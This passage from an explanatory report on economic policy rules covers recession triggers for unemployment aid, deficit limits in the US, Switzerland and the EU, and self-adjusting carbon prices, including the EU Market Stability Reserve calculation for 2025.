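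*Recession Ready*, from the Hamilton Project and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, summarises her proposal. When the trigger is met, the government would send every adult the same amount, plus half as much for each dependent child, at a total cost of 0.7 percent of GDP. It would pay again in the second year if unemployment had risen by at least 2 percentage points from its initial level. After that, payments would shrink as unemployment fell and end once unemployment was no more than 2 points above its level at the first payment. Because this baseline is fixed, the payments would not run out during a long slump, as Extended Benefits do.

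The rule's record before 2024 was good, though sources disagree on whether it was perfect. Michaillat and Saez counted no false alarms, and *Recession Ready* claims that the rule never gave a wrong signal in 50 years. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) reports that the rule signalled shortly before a recession twice, in 1959 and 1969, and once without a recession, in November 1976. Small differences in the data may explain the disagreement, since they can move a reading close to 0.5 above or below the threshold.

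Two years later, no recession appears to have followed the Sahm rule's reading of 0.53 in July 2024, though the body that dates US recessions sometimes announces one only after it has ended. No state has met a trigger for Extended Benefits since that reading either, and according to the Congressional Research Service, none has paid them for any week of unemployment since April 2022. The triggers require the insured and total unemployment rates to reach certain levels, and national unemployment was only 4.3 percent in July 2024.

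Most of the explanations for the false alarm date from August 2024, when analysts gave them as reasons to doubt the signal. About a third of the rise in unemployment over the previous year came from people who had started or resumed looking for work, which can happen in a healthy economy. Layoffs were lower than before the pandemic, employers were still adding jobs, and output was growing. Many economists also thought that unemployment had been too low to last, so some rise was likely anyway. Yet almost two-thirds of the increase came from people who had lost their jobs, mostly through temporary layoffs or because a job had ended. The labour market had weakened, but it was a mistake to infer that it would keep weakening. The Congressional Research Service notes that no theory implies that it must. The rule is based on a pattern in a small number of recessions.

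If Sahm's proposal had been law, the false alarm would have cost about $200 billion, or 0.7 percent of GDP in 2025. Whether the government spent that money would have depended on how the official unemployment rate was rounded.

### Simulating an automatic stabiliser in two recessions

Taxes and benefits that respond to the economy without a new law are called automatic stabilisers. The largest is income tax, which people pay less of when they earn less. Research reported by the Hamilton Project (2019) found that automatic stabilisers supply roughly half of the help that government budgets give in a downturn, and new laws supply the other half.

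Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers from the Great Recession*, estimated what would have happened in the last two recessions if another automatic stabiliser had replaced the new laws. Like Sahm's, their stabiliser sends payments to households, but it has a different trigger and the payments vary in size. It works in four steps.

1. Payments begin two months after the unemployment rate rises at least 0.5 points above its level three months earlier.
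2. The rate before that rise becomes the baseline for the whole recession.
3. For each point that unemployment stands above the baseline, the government pays out 1 percent of GDP, at an annual rate.
4. Payments end when unemployment falls below 5 percent.

They first subtracted the estimated effects of Congress's measures on output, jobs and inflation, and then added those of the payments. They assumed that a dollar paid to households normally adds 83 cents to output, and that a 1 percent rise in output lowers unemployment by half a percentage point. In their model, extra demand does not raise inflation while the economy has spare capacity, but raises it steeply once output is more than 1 percent above what the economy can sustain.

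| | Great Recession | COVID recession |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of Congress's measures | $1.3 trillion | $5.1 trillion |
| Cost of the simulated payments | $2.8 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| When the payments run | July 2008 to after mid-2015 | May 2020 to March 2022 |
| Unemployment, actual and simulated | 9.5% and 9.0% (late 2010) | 4.2% and 5.5% (late 2021) |
| Core inflation, actual and simulated | 1.1% and 1.1% (late 2010) | 4.9% and 3.5% (late 2021) |

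The stabiliser would have spent more than Congress did after 2008 and much less after 2020, for a total about a quarter lower. Unemployment would have fallen a little faster after 2008. After 2020, inflation would have been lower, but more people would have been out of work.

The inflation result depends heavily on the assumed steepness of the inflation curve, which Dynan and Elmendorf chose so that Congress's COVID spending would explain about half of the excess inflation in late 2021 and 2022. The simulation therefore cannot show that the spending caused that much of it. With a curve a tenth as steep, simulated inflation in late 2021 would have been 4.4 percent instead of 3.5, closer to the actual 4.9.

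The result for the Great Recession depends on how much of the money people spend. If the effect of each dollar were half as large as assumed, the stabiliser would have cost $3.3 trillion, and unemployment in late 2010 would have been 9.7 percent, slightly higher than it actually was. Many studies of bank transactions and surveys find that people spend a good part of such payments, but the economist Valerie Ramey concluded in 2025 that temporary cash transfers probably do little or nothing for the wider economy. Dynan and Elmendorf call their estimates "suggestive rather than conclusive".

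### Speed against cost and targeting

The dates in these two recessions give only weak support to the usual argument for automatic stabilisers, which is that Congress is slow. Congress passed its first stimulus act in February 2008, five months before the simulated payments would have begun. In March 2020 it acted when it could see that much of the economy was about to close, while the stabiliser's payments depended on unemployment figures and would not have started until May.

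The stabiliser does better later in a recession. The stimulus act of February 2008 was small, at $124 billion, and Congress passed a much larger one a year later. The stabiliser would have kept paying until 2015, long after most politicians had lost interest in stimulus, and would have reduced its payments as unemployment fell in 2021. Its main advantage is that it adjusts the amount and continues for as long as people are out of work, which Extended Benefits has so far failed to do.

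Payments to nearly all households are also poorly targeted, because most people keep their jobs in a recession and would receive money anyway. Unemployment benefits go to people who have lost their income and spend nearly all of what they get, so each dollar raises spending more. But research on the pandemic supplements found that higher benefits slowed the return to work. Extended benefits are also slow as a stimulus, because a worker who loses a job on the first day of a recession normally cannot draw them for six months.

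Targeting also affects how much a false alarm costs. If the Sahm rule had switched on extended benefits in August 2024, only people who had used up their regular benefits could have claimed them. There are fewer such people when jobs are easy to find, so the false alarm would have cost far less than $200 billion. A sensitive trigger therefore makes sense for extended benefits, and a more cautious one for payments to everybody. Dynan and Elmendorf's sliding amount would also limit the cost of a false alarm. At half a point above the baseline, their stabiliser would pay out about $12 billion a month, and by their account its trigger would not have been met in 2024.

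An unemployment trigger can also set off the wrong response even when it measures unemployment accurately. If an oil shortage or a broken supply chain puts people out of work, prices are probably already rising, and sending out money will push them up further. Dynan and Elmendorf suggest that a future trigger could include inflation as well as unemployment.

### The 2025 reform bill

In July 2025 Senator Ron Wyden and six colleagues introduced the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would fix most of these faults. It would require every state to use the total unemployment rate, averaged over three months, with four thresholds.

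| Total unemployment rate, in the state or nationally | Extra weeks |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 |
| 6.5% | 26 |
| 7.5% | 39 |
| 8.5% | 52 |

None of these triggers depends on a comparison with earlier years, and the bill drops that comparison from the insured rate too. The invented state above would have received 52 weeks in all three winters of its recession. The federal government would pay the whole cost, so states would no longer have a financial reason to prefer a less sensitive trigger. When a state's benefits ended, people already drawing them could continue for up to six months.

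The bill also contains a version of the Sahm rule, a signal that would start extended benefits in every state. The signal would end only when the national unemployment rate had fallen for two months in a row, was below 5.5 percent, and was less than 1.5 percentage points above its level when the signal began.

The bill would only partly fix the insured rate. It would count people on extended benefits, but it does not mention people on temporary federal extensions, who made up much of the gap in 2020. This omission would matter less than it did then, because every state would also have the total-rate triggers.

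The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Wyden introduced it, and Representative Donald Beyer introduced the same text in the House. A year later, in July 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed both bills only as introduced. By then, this Congress had enacted only one change to unemployment insurance, which stops federal benefits for people who earned $1 million or more in the year before they claimed. Dynan and Elmendorf suggest that reforms like Wyden's struggle partly because politicians get credit for passing help in a recession but not for help that an automatic rule provides. The Senate and House bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

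## Deficit limits that force corrections in the United States, Switzerland and the European Union

Extended Benefits gives money to unemployed people when a state meets the trigger, whereas a deficit limit requires a government that borrows too much to cut spending, raise taxes or, in the European Union, risk a fine. The politicians who would have to carry out these measures can often cancel them. The US Congress has cancelled most of the large corrections that its rules required, and by November 2026 the EU had never fined a country for its deficit. Switzerland has largely kept to its rule since 2003.

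### Yearly targets and automatic cuts in the United States

In 1985 the US federal deficit was $212 billion, or 5.1 percent of GDP, and Congress could not agree on how to reduce it. Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a maximum deficit for each year but did not specify which spending to cut or which taxes to raise. The maximum fell from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (Lynch, 2011) describes the yearly procedure.

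1. In August, the White House budget office and the Congressional Budget Office forecast the deficit for the coming year.
2. The Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit agency, reviewed the forecast and reported how much the government would have to cut. In most years, an excess of up to $10 billion had no consequences.
3. Congress had until October to find the savings itself.
4. If it did not, the president had to order sequestration, which means automatic cuts of a uniform percentage. Half came from defence and half from other programmes.

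The act exempted Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps and several other programmes, and it allowed only small cuts to Medicare. The remaining programmes therefore faced larger cuts, even if Congress had already trimmed them that year. Supporters of an exempt programme had little reason to offer savings, because sequestration could not cut it.

Phil Gramm, one of the three senators, said in 2011 that "it was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester". He wanted the threat of crude cuts to push Congress into a compromise.

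The indicator was easy to manipulate because it was a single forecast made in August. The government could meet the target by selling assets or by delaying a payment until after the period, neither of which would change what it spent or collected in the long run.

In July 1986, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Supreme Court struck down the second step. The Comptroller General belongs to the legislative branch, and the court ruled that he could not compel the president to act. Congress restored the automatic cuts in 1987 by giving the job to the director of the White House budget office. Because the director worked for the president, who had an interest in the result, Congress required him to use the Congressional Budget Office's methods and to explain any differences.

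The 1987 law also moved the targets, which had proved harder to reach than Congress expected.

| Fiscal year | Maximum deficit set in 1985 | Maximum deficit set in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion |
| 1991 | $0 | $64 billion |
| 1992 | – | $28 billion |
| 1993 | – | $0 |

In October 1990 the budget office forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion for 1991, against the new maximum of $64 billion. Sequestration would have cut the defence programmes it covered by 34.7 percent and other covered programmes by 31.6 percent. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed on a five-year plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion, and replaced the rule. Gramm could fairly claim that the threat of these cuts had forced a compromise, but five years after the act passed, the forecast deficit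 was more than twice a target that Congress had already relaxed.

The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 changed the indicator from the deficit to Congress's own decisions, because a deficit depends partly on the economy, which Congress doesn't control. A recession could no longer set off cuts by itself. The act capped the spending that Congress votes on each year. It also required new laws on taxes, and on benefits that continue without a yearly vote, to pay for themselves, a principle known as pay-as-you-go, or PAYGO.

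Congress also found ways around this rule once the budget was in surplus. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act* (2001) puts the cuts that sequestration would have required at $6.8 billion for 2000 and $10.5 billion for 2001, but neither took effect. In December 2002 Congress set all the PAYGO balances to zero, which ended the rule in practice.

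### The cuts of 2013

The Budget Control Act of 2011 used the same kind of threat as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings. In return for raising the federal debt limit, Congress capped yearly spending and told a twelve-member committee to find at least $1.2 trillion in further savings over ten years. If the committee failed, automatic cuts would make up the difference, split equally between defence and other spending so that both parties would dislike them.

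The committee failed in November 2011. Congress postponed the cuts by two months, and they took effect on 1 March 2013, at $85 billion for that year. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*, the only significant sequestration before then was in 1986. Few members of Congress had wanted the cuts, but to stop them, the House, the Senate and President Obama had to agree on a replacement. Later in 2013 they agreed to relax the caps for 2014 and 2015, and further deals raised them until they expired in 2021.

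### Statutory pay-as-you-go

In 2010 Congress brought back PAYGO in a new law. The White House budget office keeps two scorecards of what new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit, one averaged over five years and one over ten. A set of laws that adds $10 billion over five years and $40 billion over ten puts $2 billion a year on the five-year scorecard and $4 billion a year on the ten-year one. If either scorecard shows a net cost for the coming year when Congress ends its session, the president has 14 days to order cuts that cover the larger amount.

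No president has had to issue this order. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 laws from 2010 to 2025 whose cost Congress kept off the scorecards in whole or in part, and five that reset the balances. Together they removed $12.07 trillion from the five-year scorecard and $17.07 trillion from the ten-year one. About $2 trillion of each total fell under the act's escape clause for emergencies. Congress removed most of the rest through overrides, often a single sentence in the law that created the cost.

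The laws passed in 2025, mainly the July tax and spending law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, added $2.6 trillion to deficits over five years and $4.4 trillion over ten. The yearly averages were $529 billion and $444 billion, and the president would have had to order cuts equal to the larger amount. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* estimates that sequestration could have delivered at most $200 billion, because many programmes are wholly or partly protected. Medicare, for instance, can lose no more than 4 percent.

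Even the estimated cost of the July law depended on the method. Lynch (2026) reports two official estimates for 2025–2034. In the first, the law increases the deficit by $3.4 trillion, and in the second, it reduces the deficit by $366 billion. The second estimate counts no cost for extending expiring tax cuts because it assumes they would have continued anyway.

Congress had passed the tax law through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but excludes provisions unrelated to the budget. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* that an exemption from PAYGO could violate this restriction. Congress therefore needed a separate law to avoid the cuts, which opponents in the Senate could normally block. But those opponents didn't want the cuts either. In August 2025 the House Budget Committee Democrats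 attacked the tax law in *Trump's Big Ugly Law Triggers $536 Billion in Medicare Cuts* for the cuts that PAYGO would impose over a decade. In November Congress set both scorecards to zero in a bill to fund the government. It had done the same in December 2024, after postponing the balances for 2023 and 2024.

### The Swiss debt brake

Swiss federal debt rose steeply in the 1990s. Parliament had used the extra revenue from good years to start new projects, and then had to cut spending in the recessions that followed. In 2001, 85 percent of voters approved a constitutional rule to stop this, the debt brake, which applied from 2003. It sets a ceiling on each year's federal spending:

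G = R × y\*/y.

G is the spending ceiling, R is expected revenue, y\* is trend output and y is actual output, both adjusted for inflation. The ratio y\*/y is below 1 in a boom and above 1 in a slump. Suppose revenue is proportional to output and would be 90 billion Swiss francs (CHF) if output were on trend.

| | Output | Revenue | Factor | Spending ceiling | Required surplus or permitted deficit |
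|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom year | 2% above trend | CHF 91.8 billion | 100/102 = 0.980 | CHF 90 billion | Surplus of CHF 1.8 billion |
| Slump year | 3% below trend | CHF 87.3 billion | 100/97 = 1.031 | CHF 90 billion | Deficit of CHF 2.7 billion |

The ceiling is the same in both years, so the government has to save the extra revenue in the boom and can borrow to replace the missing revenue in the slump. For 2027, the Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026) gives a factor of 1.007, which permits a deficit of CHF 653 million. The government plans to use CHF 469 million of this.

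Revenue forecasts can be wrong and ministries can overspend, so the government checks the result at the end of the year. It records any spending above or below the ceiling in a compensation account. If the account goes into deficit, later budgets have to make up the shortfall. In 2023 spending exceeded the ceiling by CHF 0.4 billion, but after many years of underspending the account still had a surplus of CHF 20.1 billion.

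Parliament can raise the ceiling for extraordinary spending, such as the costs of the COVID-19 pandemic, by a qualified majority. *The Swiss Debt Brake* (Beljean and Geier, 2013) explains that obeying the rule in a severe crisis may be so damaging that a government breaks it, and that an escape clause lets the government respond without breaking the rule. From 2003 to 2011, extraordinary items added only CHF 1.8 billion to the debt after subtracting one-off receipts, although critics called the clause a loophole. Switzerland later closed part of the gap by requiring the government to pay back extraordinary spending as well, normally within six years. After the pandemic, it changed the law so that budget surpluses would help pay off the pandemic debt.

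The Swiss also departed from the rule in 2003, its first year. Revenue estimates had been wrong by about CHF 4 billion, and the budget had a deficit that the formula required the government to eliminate at once. Beljean and Geier write that this was neither politically feasible nor good for the economy. The government instead removed the deficit gradually, by 2006, although the rule had no provision for doing so.

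### How much of the Swiss record is due to the rule

Federal debt fell from 28.2 percent of GDP at the end of 2002 to 19.5 percent in 2012. It fell by about 27 billion francs between 2003 and 2019, according to the Federal Finance Administration's *Debt brake*, and rose again during the pandemic. But the Swiss economy grew strongly in several of those years. Beljean and Geier, who worked at the Federal Finance Administration, concede that the rule was quite easy to obey in these conditions, and Paetz, in *The Swiss debt brake after one decade*, argues that favourable conditions explain much of its success.

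Researchers have tried to separate the rule's effect from the economy's by constructing a synthetic Switzerland. They take a weighted average of countries without the rule that matches Switzerland before 2003, then compare the two afterwards. Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid (2020), in *Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt*, found that the rule lowered the debt ratio by 2.5 percentage points on average until 2010. They found no sign that the government did this by cutting investment or shifting debt to the cantons and communes. Pfeil and Feld (2024), in *Does the Swiss Debt Brake Induce Sound Federal Finances?*, found that the rule improved the budget balance by about 3.7 percentage points on average over five years.

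If both results refer to shares of GDP, they are hard to reconcile. A budget balance 3.7 points higher in each of five years would reduce debt by about 18 points, far more than Salvi and colleagues found. The effect has the same direction in both studies, but its size is uncertain.

*Do fiscal rules matter?* (Brändle and Elsener, 2024), a survey by two economists at the Swiss Federal Finance Administration, found that countries with fiscal rules generally have lower debt and better budget balances. It also describes a review of 30 studies, which found that studies tended to overestimate the effect of rules when they ignored why countries adopt them. A country whose voters dislike debt is more likely to adopt a rule, and would probably borrow less even without one. The large majority for the Swiss rule in the 2001 vote makes this a serious possibility in Switzerland.

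The debt brake has also restricted spending less than its name suggests. *The Figure 20% Debt Brake*, by the think tank Avenir Suisse, puts federal spending per citizen 20 percent higher in real terms than in 2003. The rule has mostly limited how fast spending could grow. Some economists still think it is too tight. Marius Brülhart told Swissinfo that it is the strictest in the world, and that the law implementing it is stricter than the constitution.

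### The European Union's excessive deficit procedure

EU treaties limit a government's deficit to 3 percent of GDP and its debt to 60 percent. Crossing either limit starts a process with several decisions, which the Council of the EU describes in *Excessive deficit procedure*.

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, examines the country and may propose opening a procedure.
2. The Council, where the member governments' ministers meet, decides whether the deficit is excessive.
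3. If it is, the Council recommends a path for correcting it, and the country has up to six months to act.
4. If the Council finds that the country has not taken effective action, it may impose a fine on a member of the euro area.

The country under examination can't vote, but the other governments know that they may be next.

In November 2003 France and Germany were over the 3 percent limit, and the Commission recommended moving a step closer to sanctions. Too few ministers in the Council supported this, and the Council put the procedures against both countries on hold instead. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that decision in 2004, but also held that the Council did not have to adopt the Commission's recommendations.

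After the euro crisis, the EU reversed the voting rule for fines in 2011. A fine that the Commission recommended would now take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers voted against it within ten days, so a small group of friendly governments could no longer block it.

The new rule was first seriously tested in July 2016, when the Council found that Portugal and Spain had not taken effective action. According to the European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016), the finding legally obliged the Commission to propose fines of up to 0.2 percent of GDP. The Commission recommended setting both fines at zero, and the Council agreed.

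Portugal's fine would have been about €359 million. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) finds no exceptional economic circumstances that would justify a reduction, because the Portuguese economy was growing. Portugal argued that a fine would make the deficit harder to correct, but the decision rejects this because the amount was small. It still cancels the fine because of Portugal's earlier savings and its promises of more. The reversed voting rule had made it harder for ministers to block a fine, but the Commission could still propose a fine of zero.

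A 2024 reform made fines smaller and more gradual, at up to 0.05 percent of GDP every six months. The following year, governments used an escape clause to raise defence spending. The clause applies when exceptional circumstances outside a country's control have a major effect on its public finances. PAP's *EU clears Poland, 14 other states to hike defence spending* reported that the Council activated it for 15 countries in July 2025. The Council activated it for Germany in October, allowing the country to exceed its limits by up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year for four years if the money goes to defence. By November 2026, 19 of the 27 members had activated the clause, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary*.

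In November 2026 the Commission forecast a German deficit of 4.1 percent of GDP. Subtracting the permitted defence spending left 3.3 percent, still above the limit, but the Commission did not open a procedure. An official quoted in Libero Quotidiano's *Ue, la Germania sfora sul deficit* said that German deficits often turn out lower than planned. The official also noted that a country already in a procedure can't use the defence clause to get out of it, so opening one too early is hard to undo. Waiting is a reasonable way to handle a possible false alarm, but it again leaves the result to the Commission's judgement.

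### Germany's debt brake

Germany has a stricter limit of its own. Since 2016 its constitution has restricted the federal government's structural deficit, the part not due to the state of the economy, to 0.35 percent of GDP. In 2023 the Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving unused pandemic credit into a fund for other purposes. Overriding the ruling would have required a constitutional amendment, which takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

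In March 2025 Germany's outgoing parliament amended the country's constitutional debt brake. The amendment exempted defence spending above 1 percent of GDP, allowed a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and gave the states some room to borrow. The outgoing parliament passed it after the election because parties that might have blocked it would hold more than a third of the seats in the new one.

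### The recession objection and cyclical adjustment

Many economists object that deficit limits force governments to cut spending in recessions, when cuts do the most harm. Automatic stabilisers such as income tax and unemployment benefits increase the deficit in a recession even if policy does not change, because people pay less tax and claim more in benefits. If a rule then requires cuts, people lose more income and the recession deepens.

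Gramm-Rudman-Hollings was open to this objection because its targets were fixed in dollars. The law allowed the targets to be suspended after two quarters of growth below 1 percent, or when forecasters expected the economy to shrink for two quarters. But Congress had to pass a resolution to suspend them, and the resolution could not stop cuts already in effect.

Cyclical adjustment answers much of the objection. In the slump year in the Swiss example, a plain balanced-budget rule would require CHF 2.7 billion in cuts or new taxes, whereas the debt brake lets the government borrow that amount. The EU's 2024 reform similarly sets each country a path for net expenditure, which excludes the extra unemployment benefits caused by a recession. The 3 percent limit still applies to the unadjusted deficit, with an exception for severe downturns.

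Brändle and Elsener's survey found that well-designed rules do not make governments cut more in recessions. Swiss policy was worse in the 1990s, when there was no rule, and the government did not have to cut spending in 2009. Paetz notes that the government entered that crisis with a structural surplus, so 2009 was a mild test of the rule.

Cyclical adjustment depends on trend output, which nobody can observe. The Swiss government estimates it by smoothing 24 years of GDP figures. In a long slump, the weak years gradually pull the trend down, the factor moves back towards 1, and the permitted deficit shrinks even though people are still out of work. Extended Benefits has the same flaw in its comparison with earlier years.

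### Who can override the rule, and whether lawmakers can bear the response

The simplest explanation for the different results is who can override the rule. Congress can cancel a budget law by passing another, while changing the Swiss constitution takes a referendum. This fits the history of PAYGO and helps explain the 2013 cuts, which went ahead because Congress and the president could not agree on how to stop them.

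But Congress had the same power over Gramm-Rudman-Hollings throughout, and used it differently as the cuts grew. After the Supreme Court struck down the procedure in 1986, Congress voted to confirm that year's cuts of about $11.7 billion. In 1990, when the rule required more than seven times as much, Congress replaced it. In 2003, the Swiss constitution required an immediate correction, but the government spread it over three years, which also suggests that lawmakers will not carry out a correction they find unbearable.

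Whether lawmakers accept a correction depends on more than the amount of money involved. Congress avoided fairly small cuts for 2000 and 2001, when the budget was in surplus and cutting seemed pointless. EU ministers cancelled a fine that they had called small and that would not have directly reduced the deficit. The Swiss response is easier to accept because it is an ordinary budget decision. The finance minister announces the ceiling before the ministries make their plans, and the ministries divide up what is available.

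Sequestration was meant to be hard enough to accept that Congress would act to avoid it. But as with Kydland and Prescott's flood plain, the threat has little effect if everyone expects lawmakers to back down. It worked best when cancelling the cuts was difficult or embarrassing, as in 1990, and stopped working once Congress could reset a scorecard with one sentence of legislation.

The Swiss case cannot show which explanation matters more, because the rule is hard to override, the response it requires is fairly easy to carry out, and voters wanted low debt anyway. Germany's rule was also hard to override, but politicians amended it once they wanted to spend far more on defence than it allowed.

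Bulgaria may provide a better test. In November 2026 the Commission asked the Council to find that Bulgaria and Hungary had not taken effective action. Bulgaria can be fined because it uses the euro, and Sega's *ЕК иска България да бъде глобена заради бюджетния свръхдефицит* reported that the Commission had recommended a fine of 0.02 percent of GDP, or about €25 million. The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* mentions the finding but not the fine. As a share of GDP, the fine is a tenth of the one Portugal faced in 2016. Finance ministers are due to decide on 11 December. If they approve it, the reason may be that the fine is smaller, or that Bulgaria lacks the influence France and Germany had in 2003.

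## Carbon prices and permit supplies that adjust by formula

Two climate rules in Europe change what companies and households pay to emit carbon dioxide, whereas deficit limits require politicians to cut their own budgets. In Switzerland, a tax on heating fuels goes up if national emissions from those fuels are too high. In the European Union, a formula adjusts the number of emission permits governments sell based on how many unused permits companies hold.

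### The Swiss levy on heating fuels

Switzerland has taxed the carbon in heating oil, natural gas and coal since 2008. The levy started at 12 Swiss francs (CHF) per tonne of CO2 and rose to CHF 36 in 2010. Later increases were based on the *Federal Act of 23 December 2011 on the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (reproduced by droit-bilingue.ch, 2011). Under this law, the government "may" raise the levy to at most CHF 120 if the country misses its interim targets for heating fuels.

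The government gave up most of this discretion in an ordinance, a regulation it can issue without parliament. Under the ordinance, the levy "shall be increased" when emissions exceed certain shares of their 1990 level. The thresholds below come from droit-bilingue.ch's *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012).

| Start of new rate | Year of emissions checked | Thresholds and rates per tonne | Rate that applied |
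|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | 2012 | Above 79%: CHF 60 | CHF 60 |
| January 2016 | 2014 | Above 76%: CHF 72; above 78%: CHF 84 | CHF 84 |
| January 2018 | 2016 | Above 73%: CHF 96; above 76%: CHF 120 | CHF 96 |
| January 2022 | 2020 | Above 67%: CHF 120 | CHF 120 |

The higher rate took effect two years after the emissions that triggered it, because the statistics came out in the year in between. The Federal Office for the Environment explains that the government fixed the steps in advance so that businesses and households could plan their investments. But it set two of the thresholds too late for people to do much about the emissions being tested. It adopted the threshold for 2012 emissions on 30 November 2012 and the one for 2020 emissions on 25 November 2020. People still had 13 months' notice that the levy might rise.

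At CHF 120 a tonne, the levy adds about 30 centimes to a litre of heating oil, and a step of CHF 12 adds about 3 centimes. Small steps limit the harm if a reading falls just on the wrong side of a threshold. A mild winter can reduce emissions without anyone replacing a boiler, so the figures are a good indicator only after statisticians adjust them for the weather.

Switzerland missed its target at all four checks, although emissions were falling. They were above 79 percent of the 1990 level in 2012 and, judging by the levy rate that followed, between 73 and 76 percent in 2016. The levy did not cause the whole fall. Owners also insulate old buildings for other reasons, and a third of the revenue pays for building renovation, renewable energy and new technology, which themselves reduce emissions. Ecoplan, a consultancy that evaluated the levy for the Swiss government, estimated that it had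 cut emissions by a total of a few million tonnes in its first years. Four misses in a row suggest that the steps were too small to meet the targets, or that the targets were too strict for a tax of this size.

In June 2021, 51.6 percent of Swiss voters rejected a new CO2 law. According to Swissinfo's *CO2 tax rise supported by three-quarters of Swiss residents*, the law would have raised the ceiling on the CO2 levy from CHF 120 to CHF 210 and added a tax of CHF 30 to CHF 120 on airline tickets. The levy still rose to CHF 120 seven months later, because that step was already in the ordinance and within the old ceiling. This is good evidence for automatic adjustment, since the government would probably have found it much harder to propose a higher carbon tax just after losing a referendum on one.

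The revised law, in force since January 2025, kept the same ceiling on the levy. The Federal Office for the Environment still gives the rate as CHF 120, which is the maximum. If Switzerland misses another target for heating fuels, the levy can't rise unless the law changes, and opponents could then demand another referendum.

### Proposals for a self-adjusting carbon tax in the United States

In 2009, the American economist Gilbert Metcalf proposed a carbon tax that would keep adjusting to emissions. The tax would normally rise at a fixed rate each year. If total emissions since it began exceeded a published path, the tax would rise faster until they were back on the path.

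Metcalf's test adds up emissions over several years, which makes it stricter than the Swiss one. Suppose the path allows 100, 95 and 90 million tonnes in three successive years, and a country emits 104, 97 and 89 million. A yearly test would end the tax's faster growth in the third year, because emissions that year are below the limit. Under Metcalf's test the faster growth would continue, because the country's total of 290 million tonnes is still above the 285 million allowed. The compensation account in the Swiss debt brake similarly keeps a running total.

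Marc Hafstead, Metcalf and Roberton Williams (2017) compared ways to design such a tax in *Adding Quantity Certainty to a Carbon Tax*. Drafters must decide how often to check emissions, whether to count one year's emissions or the cumulative total, and how large each increase should be. Large increases make the country more likely to meet its target but leave companies less certain what they will pay. The Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act, a 2019 bill that Congress did not pass, had a simple version in which the annual increase in a carbon fee would go from $10 to $15 after a missed target.

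### The European Union's Market Stability Reserve

The EU's Emissions Trading System fixes the quantity of emissions and leaves the price to the market. Power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies must hand in one permit, called an allowance, for each tonne of CO2 they emit. The EU issues fewer allowances each year. Governments auction some and give others to industry for free, and companies can save unused allowances for later years.

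By the end of 2012, companies had saved about 1.75 billion allowances. With so many to spare, they had little reason to invest in cleaner production. The EU therefore created the Market Stability Reserve, which since 2019 has held back allowances that governments would otherwise have auctioned.

The indicator is the number of allowances in circulation. The EU takes all the allowances issued since 2008 that are not in the reserve, then subtracts those used to cover emissions and those their owners voluntarily cancelled. The result is roughly the stock that companies have saved. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) sets out the rules.

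| Allowances in circulation at the end of a year | Change in auctions over 12 months from the next September |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | 24% of the number in circulation goes into the reserve |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Everything above 833 million goes into the reserve |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

The second row prevents a sudden jump at 833 million. If the 24 percent rule applied from that point, a surplus of 832 million would leave the auctions unchanged, while one of 834 million would remove 200 million allowances. Instead, the amount removed rises gradually from zero at a surplus of 833 million to 263 million, or 24 percent of the surplus, at 1,096 million. The lower threshold still has a jump, since the reserve releases nothing at a surplus of 401 million but 100 million allowances at 399 million.

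Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled any allowances in the reserve above 400 million, so companies can never use them. It has cancelled more than 3 billion in this way.

### The calculation for 2025

In June 2026 the Commission published the latest calculation, which covers allowances and emissions up to the end of 2025.

| | Allowances |
|---|---|
| Left over from 2008–2012 | 1,749,540,826 |
| Given out for free since 2013 | 9,229,697,547 |
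| Auctioned since 2013 | 8,779,406,500 |
| International credits and two smaller items | 834,232,558 |
| **Total supply** | **20,592,877,431** |
| Emissions since 2013 | 19,568,644,185 |
| Voluntary cancellations | 739,044 |
| **In circulation** | **1,023,494,202** |

The number in circulation is between 833 and 1,096 million, so the reserve takes the difference between it and 833 million:

1,023,494,202 − 833,000,000 = 190,494,202.

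Governments will auction 190.5 million fewer EU allowances between September 2026 and August 2027, with one twelfth of the reduction each month. Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reported that the surplus had dropped below the upper threshold for the first time. A year earlier, 1,148,049,585 allowances were in circulation, and the reserve took 24 percent of them, or about 275.5 million.

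No minister or official has to approve the result, but the response is slow. The last of these allowances will go into the reserve 20 months after the date of the reading.

### How anticipation can raise total emissions

Before the EU began cancelling allowances, closing a coal power station didn't reduce total emissions under the cap, because other companies could buy the allowances that the station no longer needed. Cancellation changed this. Over the life of the system, if companies eventually use every allowance that remains valid,

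total emissions = allowances issued − allowances cancelled.

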